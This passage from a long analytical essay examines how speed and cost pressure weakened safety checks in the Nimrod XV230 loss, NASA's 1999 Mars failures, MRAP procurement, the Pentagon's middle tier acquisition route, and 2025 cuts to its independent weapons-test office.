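The people involved mostly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. On this view, the safety case was paperwork to document something everybody knew. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights Haddon-Cave's description of the exercise as archaeology. The people preparing the safety case dug up old design data to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for ways in which it wasn't.

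A long record of safe flying is evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a fleet flies 100,000 hours without a particular accident, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the accident happens less than about three times per 100,000 hours. The record also has to come from the same aircraft doing the same things. Nimrods had no air-to-air refuelling for their first 13 years, and by the time of the accident they were gathering intelligence over Iraq and Afghanistan, as SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, notes in its account of the case. Their early years of patrolling the sea therefore provided little evidence about the safety of these later flights.

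A failure in November 2004 also gave specific reason to doubt the record. A hot air duct feeding the conditioning pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which survived. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the safety case still rated the duct hazard tolerable when it was completed the following year. Like the shuttle engineers whom Vaughan studied, the people responsible for the Nimrod carried on after a failure that the aircraft had survived.

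Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. His claim deserves less suspicion than most made in hindsight, because the analysts had already listed the hazard and simple measures against it were available. After the crash, the RAF limited how much fuel crews could put in the No. 1 tank and stopped them using the hot air pipe to the conditioning pack. Some danger remained, and in November 2007 another Nimrod had a major fuel leak in mid-air and diverted to Kandahar. The RAF then suspended air-to-air refuelling for the whole fleet.

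### Cuts, delays and the replies

Haddon-Cave placed much of the blame higher up. The ministry's logistics organisation had a target of cutting its output costs by 20 percent in five years, and it reorganised repeatedly to meet it. A 1998 report had already warned of the conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, which carries the inquiry's chapter on these years, argues that the safety regime became weaker when the ageing Nimrod needed more care and a stronger regime. One former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

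Slow procurement also contributed to the fatal accident. The Nimrod's replacement, the MRA4, was years late, and Haddon-Cave wrote that without those delays XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006. Reformers who complain that ordinary military purchasing is too slow could fairly cite this accident, even though an urgent procedure had helped to create the hazard.

The inquiry strongly criticised ten individuals: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two former heads of defence logistics. BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). With the wreckage gone, this is true in a narrow sense, but it does not explain why the company handed over an analysis with so many hazards open. QinetiQ said it wanted time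 to digest the report and would try to learn from it.

Baber admitted at the inquest, before the inquiry reported, that he had made mistakes in a hazard assessment that could have identified the fault. Browne and the head of the RAF apologised when the board's findings came out in December 2007. Bob Ainsworth, defence secretary by the time the inquiry reported, also apologised in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009).

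*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critic's website, disputes Haddon-Cave's history. It traces the decline in safety management to policies of 1987 and 1988, a decade before the cuts he emphasised, and partly defends Baber. If the earlier date is right, standards were already slipping when British Aerospace made the refuelling equipment permanent, which would help to explain why the normal process did no better than the urgent one. Haddon-Cave blamed structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference, and thought the coroner had gone too far in accusing the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety".

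His own inquiry was formally less independent than one might expect. It had no statutory powers, sat in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought the inquiry proved its independence by the conclusions it reached and by its willingness to name people. The comparison with QinetiQ suggests that an organisation chart is a poor guide to independence.

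### The Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, and the central one was to create a single regulator for military airworthiness, separate from the teams that buy and support aircraft. Ainsworth announced the new body to MPs in December 2009, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010 and issued its regulations in August 2011. It took over regulating equipment, flight operations and airspace. Its director general reports to the permanent under-secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, so the authority is separate from project managers but still inside the ministry.

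Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to bring safety cases in-house and rename them "risk cases". They were to be short and easy to understand, front-line staff were to play a major part in writing them, and the writers were to revise them in light of experience. Revision is the recommendation most relevant to urgent modifications. A wartime modification may have to go ahead on thin evidence, but someone can review that evidence when the war ends and again when the aircraft's role changes.

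The government kept release-to-service authorities, the offices that formally approve an aircraft for use, within the Army, Navy and RAF rather than moving them to the new regulator. The MAA External Audit Panel recorded this as an agreed adjustment to Haddon-Cave's plan and counted the recommendation as complete. The arrangement is defensible because the services understand what they need from an aircraft and how they will use it, but it also left formal approval of an urgently modified aircraft with the service that urgently wanted it.

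## NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

In the 1990s, NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, wanted more missions for less money, and he made lighter supervision part of ordinary policy. He had no emergency to justify it, unlike the engineers who rushed the Nimrod's refuelling system during a war. Under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", NASA would launch not a few huge spacecraft but many small ones, each with a small team and a capped budget.

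According to the *Report on Project Management in NASA* (NASA, 2000), managers could now work outside the agency's traditional methods and designed each mission to fit a fixed cost. The report also describes a move from "oversight" of contractors to "insight". Civil servants had supervised every task a contractor performed, but now far fewer people monitored the contracts. Much of this resembled the Skunk Works, though with a firmer limit on costs.

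The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which manages NASA's Mars missions, had usually run one to four flight projects in a given year. Within three years it was running 10 to 15 at once, while many of its experienced managers were retiring.

### Counting the successes

The policy began well. Mars Pathfinder, the first Mars mission run fully under it, landed on 4 July 1997 and put a small rover on the surface. Mars Global Surveyor, which followed some of its principles, was still mapping the planet years later. Deep Space 1 proved that an ion engine could drive a spacecraft between planets. But between September and December 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, the Mars Polar Lander and two small probes called Deep Space 2.

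Goldin commissioned a review led by Thomas Young, a retired executive of Lockheed Martin, which had built both of the larger spacecraft. Young was therefore not an obviously independent choice, but he blamed the company heavily. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), which presented his team's findings, covered six missions (counting the two probes as one), three of which had failed.

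Ed Weiler, NASA's science chief, preferred to measure success by the dollar value of the hardware. *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures* (Harwood, 2000) reports that he put the hardware launched since 1992 at about $18 billion and the losses at $500 million, a success rate of 97 percent. This is a poor measure of how the cheap missions did, because expensive ones dominate the total. If an agency launches one $1 billion spacecraft that works and five $50 million ones that all fail, its success rate is 80 percent by value and 17 percent by mission. Weiler's $18 billion must have included large conventional missions such as Cassini, the Saturn probe.

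The count of three in six is not much better, since six is a small number and NASA ordered the review because of the failures. The count also depends on when it was made. The board that investigated the Climate Orbiter observed that NASA had rated the mission "extremely successful" until right before it reached Mars.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

The Climate Orbiter launched on 11 December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals from the Polar Lander. It used spinning wheels to stay pointed in the right direction. The wheels had to spin faster and faster to counter the push of sunlight on its single, off-centre solar panel, so the spacecraft periodically fired its thrusters to let them slow down. Each firing also nudged it slightly off course, which the navigators had to allow for. The firings came 10 to 14 times more often than they expected.

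Ground software calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing. The specification required newton-seconds, but according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the software produced pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons.

Suppose a firing had an impulse of one pound-force second, or 4.45 newton-seconds. The file would contain the number 1, which the navigation software would read as 1 newton-second, leaving out 78 percent of the push. The spacecraft had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch, so the firing would change its speed by 4.45/629, or about 7.1 millimetres per second, but the navigators would allow for only 1.6. Over 100 days, ignoring gravity, the missing 5.5 millimetres per second adds up to about 47 kilometres.

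Tracking from Earth did not expose the error quickly, because it measured speed only along the line of sight and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways to that line. As the spacecraft approached, the estimates of its closest pass above Mars kept falling:

| Closest approach on arrival | Altitude |
|---|---|
| Plan for the last course correction, 15 September 1999 | 226 km |
| Estimates over the following week | 150–170 km |
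| Estimate about an hour before arrival | as low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive | 80 km |
| Reconstruction afterwards, with the correct units | 57 km |

The planned altitude was 146 kilometres above the lowest the spacecraft could survive, but it arrived 169 kilometres below that plan. On 23 September its signal disappeared behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than expected, and NASA never regained contact.

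In a press release that SpaceRef reprinted as *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed the loss on the checks that should have detected the error, rather than on the error itself. This seems right. NASA's mishap board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end, and it could not establish that anyone had independently verified it. Either check would very probably have caught the error, because anyone who ran a known thruster firing through the software and compared the output with the specification would have seen a result 4.45 times too small.

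The people who might have noticed the error later were badly placed to do so. The navigators joined shortly before launch and had missed the main design reviews. A team leader and one navigator handled the Climate Orbiter, in an organisation flying three missions at once. The organisation had no mission assurance manager, whose job would have included making sure the file met its specification. No independent group of navigators reviewed the trajectory. The spacecraft's computer used the right units and sent its figures to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

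Even so, within a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, they could tell that the numbers didn't fit. Formatting errors had kept them from using the files for the previous four months. They discussed the problem by email instead of filing a formal report and, as with the Nimrod's fuel hazard, the problem was detected but not resolved, even though five months remained. Shortly before arrival, the team talked about an emergency manoeuvre to raise the trajectory, but nobody had prepared the procedure or decided when to use it.

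### Mars Polar Lander

The Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth as planned, and made no further contact. It could not send data during its descent, so nobody knows for certain what happened. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) lists seven plausible causes. The investigators had little doubt that the engines had shut down too early.

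Each of Mars Polar Lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. When the legs snapped open at about 1,500 metres, the jolt could trigger a brief false signal. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, so a false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would always register as a touchdown and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never would. In tests, the average length of the false signals ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds.

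At 40 metres the software checked whether the sensors were giving false readings. They were not, because the jolt had passed about a minute earlier. But the recorded touchdown was still in memory, and the software would have used it to cut the engines at once. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second, and Martian gravity, about 3.7 metres per second squared, would have accelerated it to about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour) before it hit the ground. The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second. Engineers later fixed the fault for the next lander with a single line of code that cleared the record.

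Lockheed Martin's systems engineers had tried to prevent this by requiring the software to ignore the sensors until the lander was close to the ground, but the document the programmers worked from omitted that requirement. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown software line by line without the sensor specialist, who would probably have known about those signals.

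The best chance to catch the fault came on 4 June 1998, when technicians deployed the legs with the flight software running. They had wired the sensors incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, so no signals got through. They corrected the wiring and confirmed that the sensors worked by pushing up on the footpads, but they did not deploy the legs again. JPL's investigators thought a rerun "might have" revealed the fault, while Young told reporters that the system test should have done so. Young's view is easier to defend for a test that recorded how the software responded, since most leg deployments produced signals long enough to trigger the fault. But the 1998 test took place in a building, and somebody would still have had to notice that the software had stored a touchdown in memory.

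After the loss of the Climate Orbiter, further review came very close to catching the problem with the Mars Polar Lander. JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts, independent of the project, to work out how the landing might fail, and they identified a premature touchdown signal as one possibility. They needed a test to rule it out, but they had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described how the software had been designed and tested.

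### What the budget left out

Pathfinder cost about $200 million to develop, in 1999 dollars. The Mars '98 project had about $190 million to develop both an orbiter and a lander, with about three times as much science as Pathfinder. NASA's assessment team concluded that the project was underfunded by at least 30 percent. The shortfall was at least $57 million if that is a percentage of what the project spent, or at least about $81 million if it is a percentage of what the project needed.

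The team had a fixed budget, a launch date tied to Mars opportunities that come about every 26 months, a weight limit set by the rocket, and instruments that NASA had already chosen. It could stay within these limits only by reducing its safety margins and accepting more risk. Deep Space 1 also started with too little margin, but it did not depend on a Mars launch window, so NASA postponed the launch by several months and reduced what the mission had to do.

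About ten JPL managers and engineers, with part-time help, oversaw Mars '98. Many of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. In many important technical areas, one person worked alone, with nobody to check the result.

The project still held many reviews, and JPL's investigators thought most of them were thorough, but the cuts had made them much less independent. The flight system manager chaired all the subsystem reviews, a job JPL normally gave to an outside expert. When reviewers raised a concern, the project usually accepted Lockheed Martin's answer without an independent technical check.

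Senior managers knowingly approved some of the other omissions. The Deep Space 2 probes were supposed to hit the ground at about 200 metres per second and keep working, and the original plan included an impact test of a complete, powered probe. The project cancelled the test to save time and keep the hardware for other uses, and senior officials at JPL and NASA headquarters agreed in 1998. Both probes vanished, and investigators could not identify the cause, so it is unknown whether the test would have saved them. Young's team judged that the probes had not been ready to launch.

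Approval of the budget was much more confused. NASA headquarters thought it was setting objectives that JPL could challenge, but JPL treated them as orders. JPL tried to please its customer and did not spell out the risks, which headquarters took for agreement. Lockheed Martin had made an aggressive bid and did not formally warn JPL of departures from accepted practice. Each organization could reasonably believe that another had accepted the residual risk.

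Some members of Congress disagreed that money was the answer. AIP's *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Mars Missions* reports that Representative Dana Rohrabacher called bigger budgets and more staff "an easy way out." In a statement published by SpaceNews, a member of Congress pointed out that NASA had received more than it requested in four of the previous six years. This makes the shortage look more like NASA's choice, though it doesn't show that Mars '98 had enough money.

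Young's comparison also suffers from hindsight, because his team knew which missions had worked when it praised Pathfinder's managers for following sound principles. According to JPL's investigators, Pathfinder's parachute had not gone through an extensive qualification programme either. It opened, and its success became evidence that the design was reliable enough for the Polar Lander.

Neither Young's team nor the mishap board wanted to abandon the policy. The mishap board proposed reviewing contractors' work in more depth without going back to supervising every task. In remarks carried by Spaceflight Now, Goldin maintained that the approach meant "doing our work smarter". NASA delayed the next landing mission, put one official in charge of Mars exploration and created a reserve fund for unexpected costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*. Weiler admitted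 that the agency had asked JPL to "do the impossible".

### When a mission is too fast and too cheap

In May 2000, David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation presented a study of when planetary missions become too fast and too cheap. He scored each spacecraft on an index of complexity and compared that score with its cost and development time. A small budget that may be safe for a simple spacecraft is a warning sign for a complicated one. Mars '98, with two spacecraft for the price of Pathfinder, is the obvious example.

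Smart, Fryer and Born (2001), in *Exploring the Limits of "Faster, Better, Cheaper" With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, called Bearden's study pioneering and highly critical of the policy. But they found that its conclusions differed from the experience of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where two of them worked. The kind of mission may explain some of the difference, since Goddard builds many satellites that stay near Earth and can launch late.

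Later work that Bearden co-wrote supports that guess. The Aerospace Corporation (2008) compared 10 planetary missions with 56 in Earth orbit:

| | Planetary | Earth-orbiting |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 10 | 56 |
| Successful | 30% | 84% |
| Partly successful | 40% | 7% |
| Catastrophic failure | 30% | 9% |
| Average schedule growth | 3.9% | 38.3% |

Planetary missions rarely ran late, because a delayed spacecraft could miss its launch window. They also failed or fell short much more often than other missions, with seven out of ten doing so compared with nine out of 56. If the two groups were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. The evidence is weaker for catastrophic failures alone, which affected three of the ten planetary missions and five of the 56 others. A gap that large would occur by chance almost one time in ten.

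The figures are consistent with the idea that teams with a fixed launch date cut checks when they run out of time, but also with the simpler explanation that landing on Mars is harder than orbiting the Earth. Bearden's index is meant to account for this by comparing missions of similar difficulty, but someone has to decide what counts as difficult, and it is easy to choose measures after the fact that separate successes from failures. Cost is also an unreliable measure, because a mission that gets into trouble may receive extra money, which makes well-funded missions look worse than they are.

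A better test of the index is a forecast Bearden made before NASA's twin Mars Exploration Rovers landed. The Space Review reports that even a low cost estimate of $480 million, which excluded the launch and the second rover, put them among largely successful missions of similar complexity and budget. "MER is very fast, but we think NASA funded it adequately", Bearden concluded. Both rovers landed safely in January 2004. This single correct prediction suggests that a mission can succeed on a short schedule if it is adequately funded.

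### The case for losing a few

Defenders of cheap missions accept that more of them will fail. Supercluster, writing about a more recent NASA programme of small planetary missions, asks whether 80 percent of the reliability for a tenth of the cost would be worthwhile. If a conventional mission succeeds 95 percent of the time, an agency could spend the same money on ten small missions that each succeed 76 percent of the time, and expect 7.6 successes instead of 0.95. The small missions would return more science in total if each successful one returned more than an eighth as much as a successful large one.

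Whether low-cost missions produce high-impact science is disputed. Koeppel and Dreier of the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, analysed 90 NASA science missions launched between 1994 and 2023 and concluded that relying mainly on missions under $100 million would not produce such science, Universe Today reports. *Planetary Society Calls for Cool Heads in Heated NASA Debate* (2000) was more supportive of the policy, urging NASA not to slow down too much after the Mars losses. The two positions are compatible, because Pathfinder cost twice as much as the missions Koeppel and Dreier had in mind.

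The case for many small missions does little to justify Mars '98. A writer for TerraDaily wanted NASA to fly large numbers of simple spacecraft, each with a task suited to a small spacecraft, and warned that attempting complex missions with inadequate resources creates "a gambler's mentality". In a later panel discussion, described in *Space Exploration on a Budget Balances Risk and Innovation*, Bearden similarly complained that NASA puts "unreasonable pressure" on every mission when it should choose its priorities and fund those properly.

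A portfolio of missions protects an agency only if the missions fail for separate reasons. If two spacecraft each have a 20 percent chance of failing independently, the chance of losing both is 4 percent. NASA's Climate Orbiter and Polar Lander shared a budget, a contractor, a development manager and an overstretched operations team, so their chances of success were far from independent.

The losses were tolerable, unlike the Nimrod's, because nobody was aboard. NASA could write off a spacecraft and use what it learned on the next one, but only if it knew why the spacecraft had failed. The Polar Lander's managers had left out the equipment to transmit during descent because it would not help the lander reach the ground, and senior officials agreed. JPL's investigators called this decision defensible for the project but not for the programme. Engineers found the touchdown fault largely by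 luck, when someone testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the engines still shut down.

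## Fast purchasing in the US military, from 2007 to 2026

NASA could accept losing a few Mars probes to move faster. The Pentagon could tolerate much less failure in 2007, when it rushed to buy armoured trucks for troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The trucks, called Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles (MRAPs), reached the troops before the military had finished testing them. The purchase is still one of the best examples of fast buying that kept its most important check.

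Fast purchasing later became routine. Congress created a permanent fast route for weapons programmes, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the staff of the office that independently checks whether weapons work.

### Armoured trucks for Iraq

By July 2008, homemade bombs accounted for about 75 percent of casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. The standard vehicle, the Humvee, had a flat bottom that took the full force of a bomb buried in the road, even with extra armour. A mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP) sits higher off the ground and has a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast to the sides.

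In *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (2009), Michael Sullivan of GAO, the congressional watchdog, told Congress how the programme had moved so quickly. The Pentagon kept its requirements to a minimum and accepted only proven technology, so companies offered trucks they had already designed or could easily adapt. It gave contracts to nine companies and promised to buy at least four vehicles from each for testing. One company could not deliver its test vehicles on time and another's did not meet the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps, which ran the purchase, ended both contracts. The government installed the radios and other electronics itself, which spared the manufacturers a complicated job.

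Normal policy required full testing before troops received a vehicle. For the MRAP, the military tested, built and delivered at the same time, under a plan that the Pentagon's independent test director approved in 2007. The development tests had three phases:

1. The first vehicles went through limited blast and driving tests, and some users tried them out.
2. Testers checked the vehicles against the full level of blast protection the military wanted, drove them further and added the radios and electronics.
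3. Testers used the more powerful bombs that were beginning to appear, drove each vehicle 12,000 miles, and checked the effects of lightning, electromagnetic pulses and chemical decontamination.

The military based new orders on the test results so far, but it ordered thousands of MRAPs before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the equipment in realistic conditions. The risk was reasonable because testers first checked blast protection, which was the whole reason for buying the truck. If a truck later turned out to be unreliable after 10,000 miles, mechanics could fix it.

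Production started in February 2007 with ten vehicles. By March 2008 the companies had built 6,935, and by July 2009 they had built 16,204, of which 13,848 were with the troops. Congress had provided about $22.7 billion by then. The final total was 27,000 vehicles for $45 billion, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math*.

Few programmes could copy everything that was done for the MRAP. The defense secretary made it his top priority, and suppliers had to fill MRAP orders before most others. The Army secretary also waived a restriction on which countries could supply armour steel. Some manufacturers bought steel with their own money before they had orders.

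Even so, the troops waited a long time. Commanders asked for better-protected vehicles in February 2005. The Marine Corps first responded with more heavily armoured Humvees, and 21 months passed before it ordered its first 144 MRAPs. The MRAP reached initial operational capability in October 2007, about 33 months after the request. Testing can't explain the nearly two-thirds of the wait that came before the first contract, because the programme had nothing to test yet. Fast purchasing could do little to shorten that period either, because the Marine Corps was still deciding what it wanted.

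### Rollovers and lives saved

MRAPs were tall and heavy, which made them more likely to tip over, and many roads in Iraq ran along raised banks beside ditches and canals. A Marine Corps report of June 2008 counted 66 MRAP accidents in seven months, about 40 of them rollovers. GAO's Sullivan reported that problems with handling, safety and reliability had forced the military to modify designs, repair finished vehicles and change how troops used them. The Army's evaluators rated every version survivable, but effective only "with limitations", including size, weight and mobility.

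Longer testing would probably have exposed the handling problem before so many trucks reached Iraq. It might have led to better driver training and clearer limits on where to drive them. It seems much less likely that the military would have held the trucks back, since bombs were by far the bigger danger. The Pentagon later bought a separate all-terrain version for Afghanistan's worse roads, at a cost GAO put at $12.5 billion.

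Whether the MRAPs were worth their $45 billion cost is a separate dispute. In 2011 the military estimated that they had saved as many as 40,000 lives. A senior defense official admitted the following year that this was too high, according to *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. The revised minimum was just over 2,000. The cost per life saved is about $1.1 million under the first estimate and up to $22.5 million under the second.

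The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012 that the MRAPs had not been worth buying. In a passage quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, they estimated that giving infantry units vehicles with medium armour had saved one life for every seven vehicles, at a cost of $1 million to $2 million per life. They wrote that the MRAPs, at $600,000 apiece, "did not save more lives than medium armored vehicles did". According to Breaking Defense (2012), the Pentagon replied that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee.

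Both claims could be true. The Pentagon compared what happens when a bomb hits each type of vehicle, while the economists compared deaths in whole units as their vehicles changed. If commanders send MRAPs down more dangerous roads, or insurgents respond with bigger bombs, a better truck may not reduce a unit's deaths by much. But units may receive better trucks just when the fighting gets worse, which would hide some of the benefit. Rohlfs and Sullivan adjusted for the level of combat, though it is hard to adjust for everything that makes one road deadlier than another.

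There is strong evidence that MRAPs protected the people inside them, but much weaker evidence that they were a better buy than armoured Humvees. Blast tests can show that a truck protects its crew without showing that the military should buy 27,000 of them.

### The middle tier

GAO's Sullivan doubted that other programmes could get the MRAP's priority and nearly unlimited money, but he thought they could copy its simple requirements and use of mature technology. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, went further in 2009 and proposed a new agency to deliver a "75 percent solution" quickly. The Air Force had already opened a smaller office of this kind, the Rapid Capabilities Office, in 2003, and the Army opened its own in 2016.

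Congress created a route that all the services could use. Section 804 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2016 set up the "middle tier of acquisition", which sits between urgent wartime purchases and the full process for major weapons. It has two paths:

- **Rapid prototyping** is for new technology. A programme has five years from an approved requirement to demonstrate a prototype in realistic conditions and leave the troops with something they can use.
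- **Rapid fielding** is for proven technology. A programme has six months to begin production and five years to finish delivering the equipment.

Middle tier programmes are exempt from the joint requirements process, through which the services agree on what a new weapon has to do, and from the Pentagon's main directive on acquisition, unless the Pentagon's guidance for the route reimposes those rules. The exemption resembles the charter that freed General Schriever's missile office from its overseers, except that any suitable programme can apply.

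Congress did not exempt these programmes from testing. The 2016 act called for a process to demonstrate and evaluate what they produce. A 2020 Pentagon instruction also sets testing rules for the middle tier and requires every weapons programme, whatever its purchasing route, to test its defences against cyberattack.

Independent oversight of those tests is less certain. The law does not count middle tier programmes as "major defense acquisition programs", however much they cost, and the route falls outside the test office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office can still add a middle tier programme to its oversight list, and Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to do more of this. In February 2026 the list included 15 of about 110 middle tier efforts.

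The route has also been slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 23 of the largest middle tier programmes, which will cost at least $49 billion. Of 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. GAO rates technologies from 1 to 9 for maturity, and generally calls them mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of the 18 programmes began with technology at level 3 or 4, which had worked only in a laboratory.

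These programmes then spent their five years doing research. Technology for seven of the eight still on the route remained immature. Eleven programmes had started without identifying the technologies they depended on, and the Army did not identify those for its XM30 fighting vehicle until seven years after the vehicle joined the route. The middle tier effort for the Navy's planned hypersonic anti-ship missile ended early because the programme was cancelled before it delivered anything.

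The Air Force began replacing the B-52 bomber's engines through the middle tier and now expects to take a total of 14 years to deliver a first capability, compared with an average of just over 12 for major programmes. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison slightly favours the F-15EX, since it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s. But the MRAP had the same advantage, and GAO argues that fast programmes should begin with technology that already works.

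The Pentagon's policy contributed to confusion about whether programmes could use the middle tier to develop technology. Officials said the middle tier was unsuitable for programmes that mainly develop technology, but also let programmes use it to mature their technology before moving to another route. GAO recommended that fast programmes either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

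GAO was measuring delivery, so its figures can't show whether middle tier weapons are less safe. They do suggest that paperwork was only one cause of delay. A faulty engine inlet contributed to nearly two years of delay on the B-52, and exempting a programme from the requirements process doesn't fix that kind of problem.

### The Pentagon's independent testers

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the Pentagon's nearest equivalent to the independent engineering authority that the Columbia investigators wanted at NASA. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the people who buy the weapons.

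On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. To justify the cut, he cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

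The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, while a defense official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians worked there. The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
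| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office got some posts back, mostly in space and cyber, but the group covering land warfare still had only about a quarter of its original staffing. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise. They lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped work on the contract with the research institute that stored the data. The office also lost nearly all its senior civilian executives, whose rank had let them deal with the services' purchasing officials as equals.

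The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts don't explain all of the drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. The office decided it no longer needed to oversee others. Staff also worried that the services might use the middle tier to avoid operational testing and live-fire testing, in which testers fire real weapons at a vehicle or aircraft to see how well it survives. GAO reported this concern but did not identify a programme that had done so.

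GAO also did not identify any defective weapon that had reached the troops because of the cuts. This is only mildly reassuring, because the people most likely to find such a defect lost their jobs, and a fault can take years to appear in service, as the Nimrod's did.

Hegseth's case for the cuts has some merit. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and a test office can waste a programme's time. But the Pentagon can speed up testing without reducing it. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon, including involving testers while a programme is still planning its purchase and testing in repeated short cycles. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

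Congress has since pushed back with the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Congress also gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had still not reported in May 2026.

By the end of July the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth asking him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They also said the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations. The reports were still missing on 31 August, when Military Times published Terrill (2026), *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Like the secrecy about the U-2's crashes, removing the reports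 keeps engineers and soldiers elsewhere from learning from the test results.

### The Army's network and the Navy's drone boats

In July 2025 the Army hired a team led by Anduril, a defence technology company, with the data company Palantir as a partner, to build a prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control network. The network connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The contract was worth $99.6 million and gave the team less than a year to deliver the prototype to the 4th Infantry Division, according to Defense News' *Anduril wins $100M deal to build US Army’s next-gen C2 ecosystem* (2025).

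Seven weeks after the Army announced the deal, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office that oversees the Army's information systems, wrote a memo about an early version of the system. Chiulli told colleagues to treat it as "very high risk", Reuters reported in Stone (2025), *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", Chiulli wrote, as quoted in *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army*. Any authorised user could reach all the data, and the system kept no log of what users did, so an enemy who got in might have stayed there unnoticed.

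The Army replied that it had already dealt with several of the risks, Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril said the memo described an outdated version. According to Particle's news summary, *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, and the Army's chief information officer said engineers had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks.

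These replies are plausible. A two-month-old prototype is bound to have security flaws, and finding them early is a good reason to build one. But access controls and activity logs are basic parts of a secure system, and they are much easier to include from the start than to add after dozens of applications depend on the network. The Army also avoided the worst outcome because the programme, though fast, still had someone whose job was to judge security, and that person examined the prototype and recorded its flaws.

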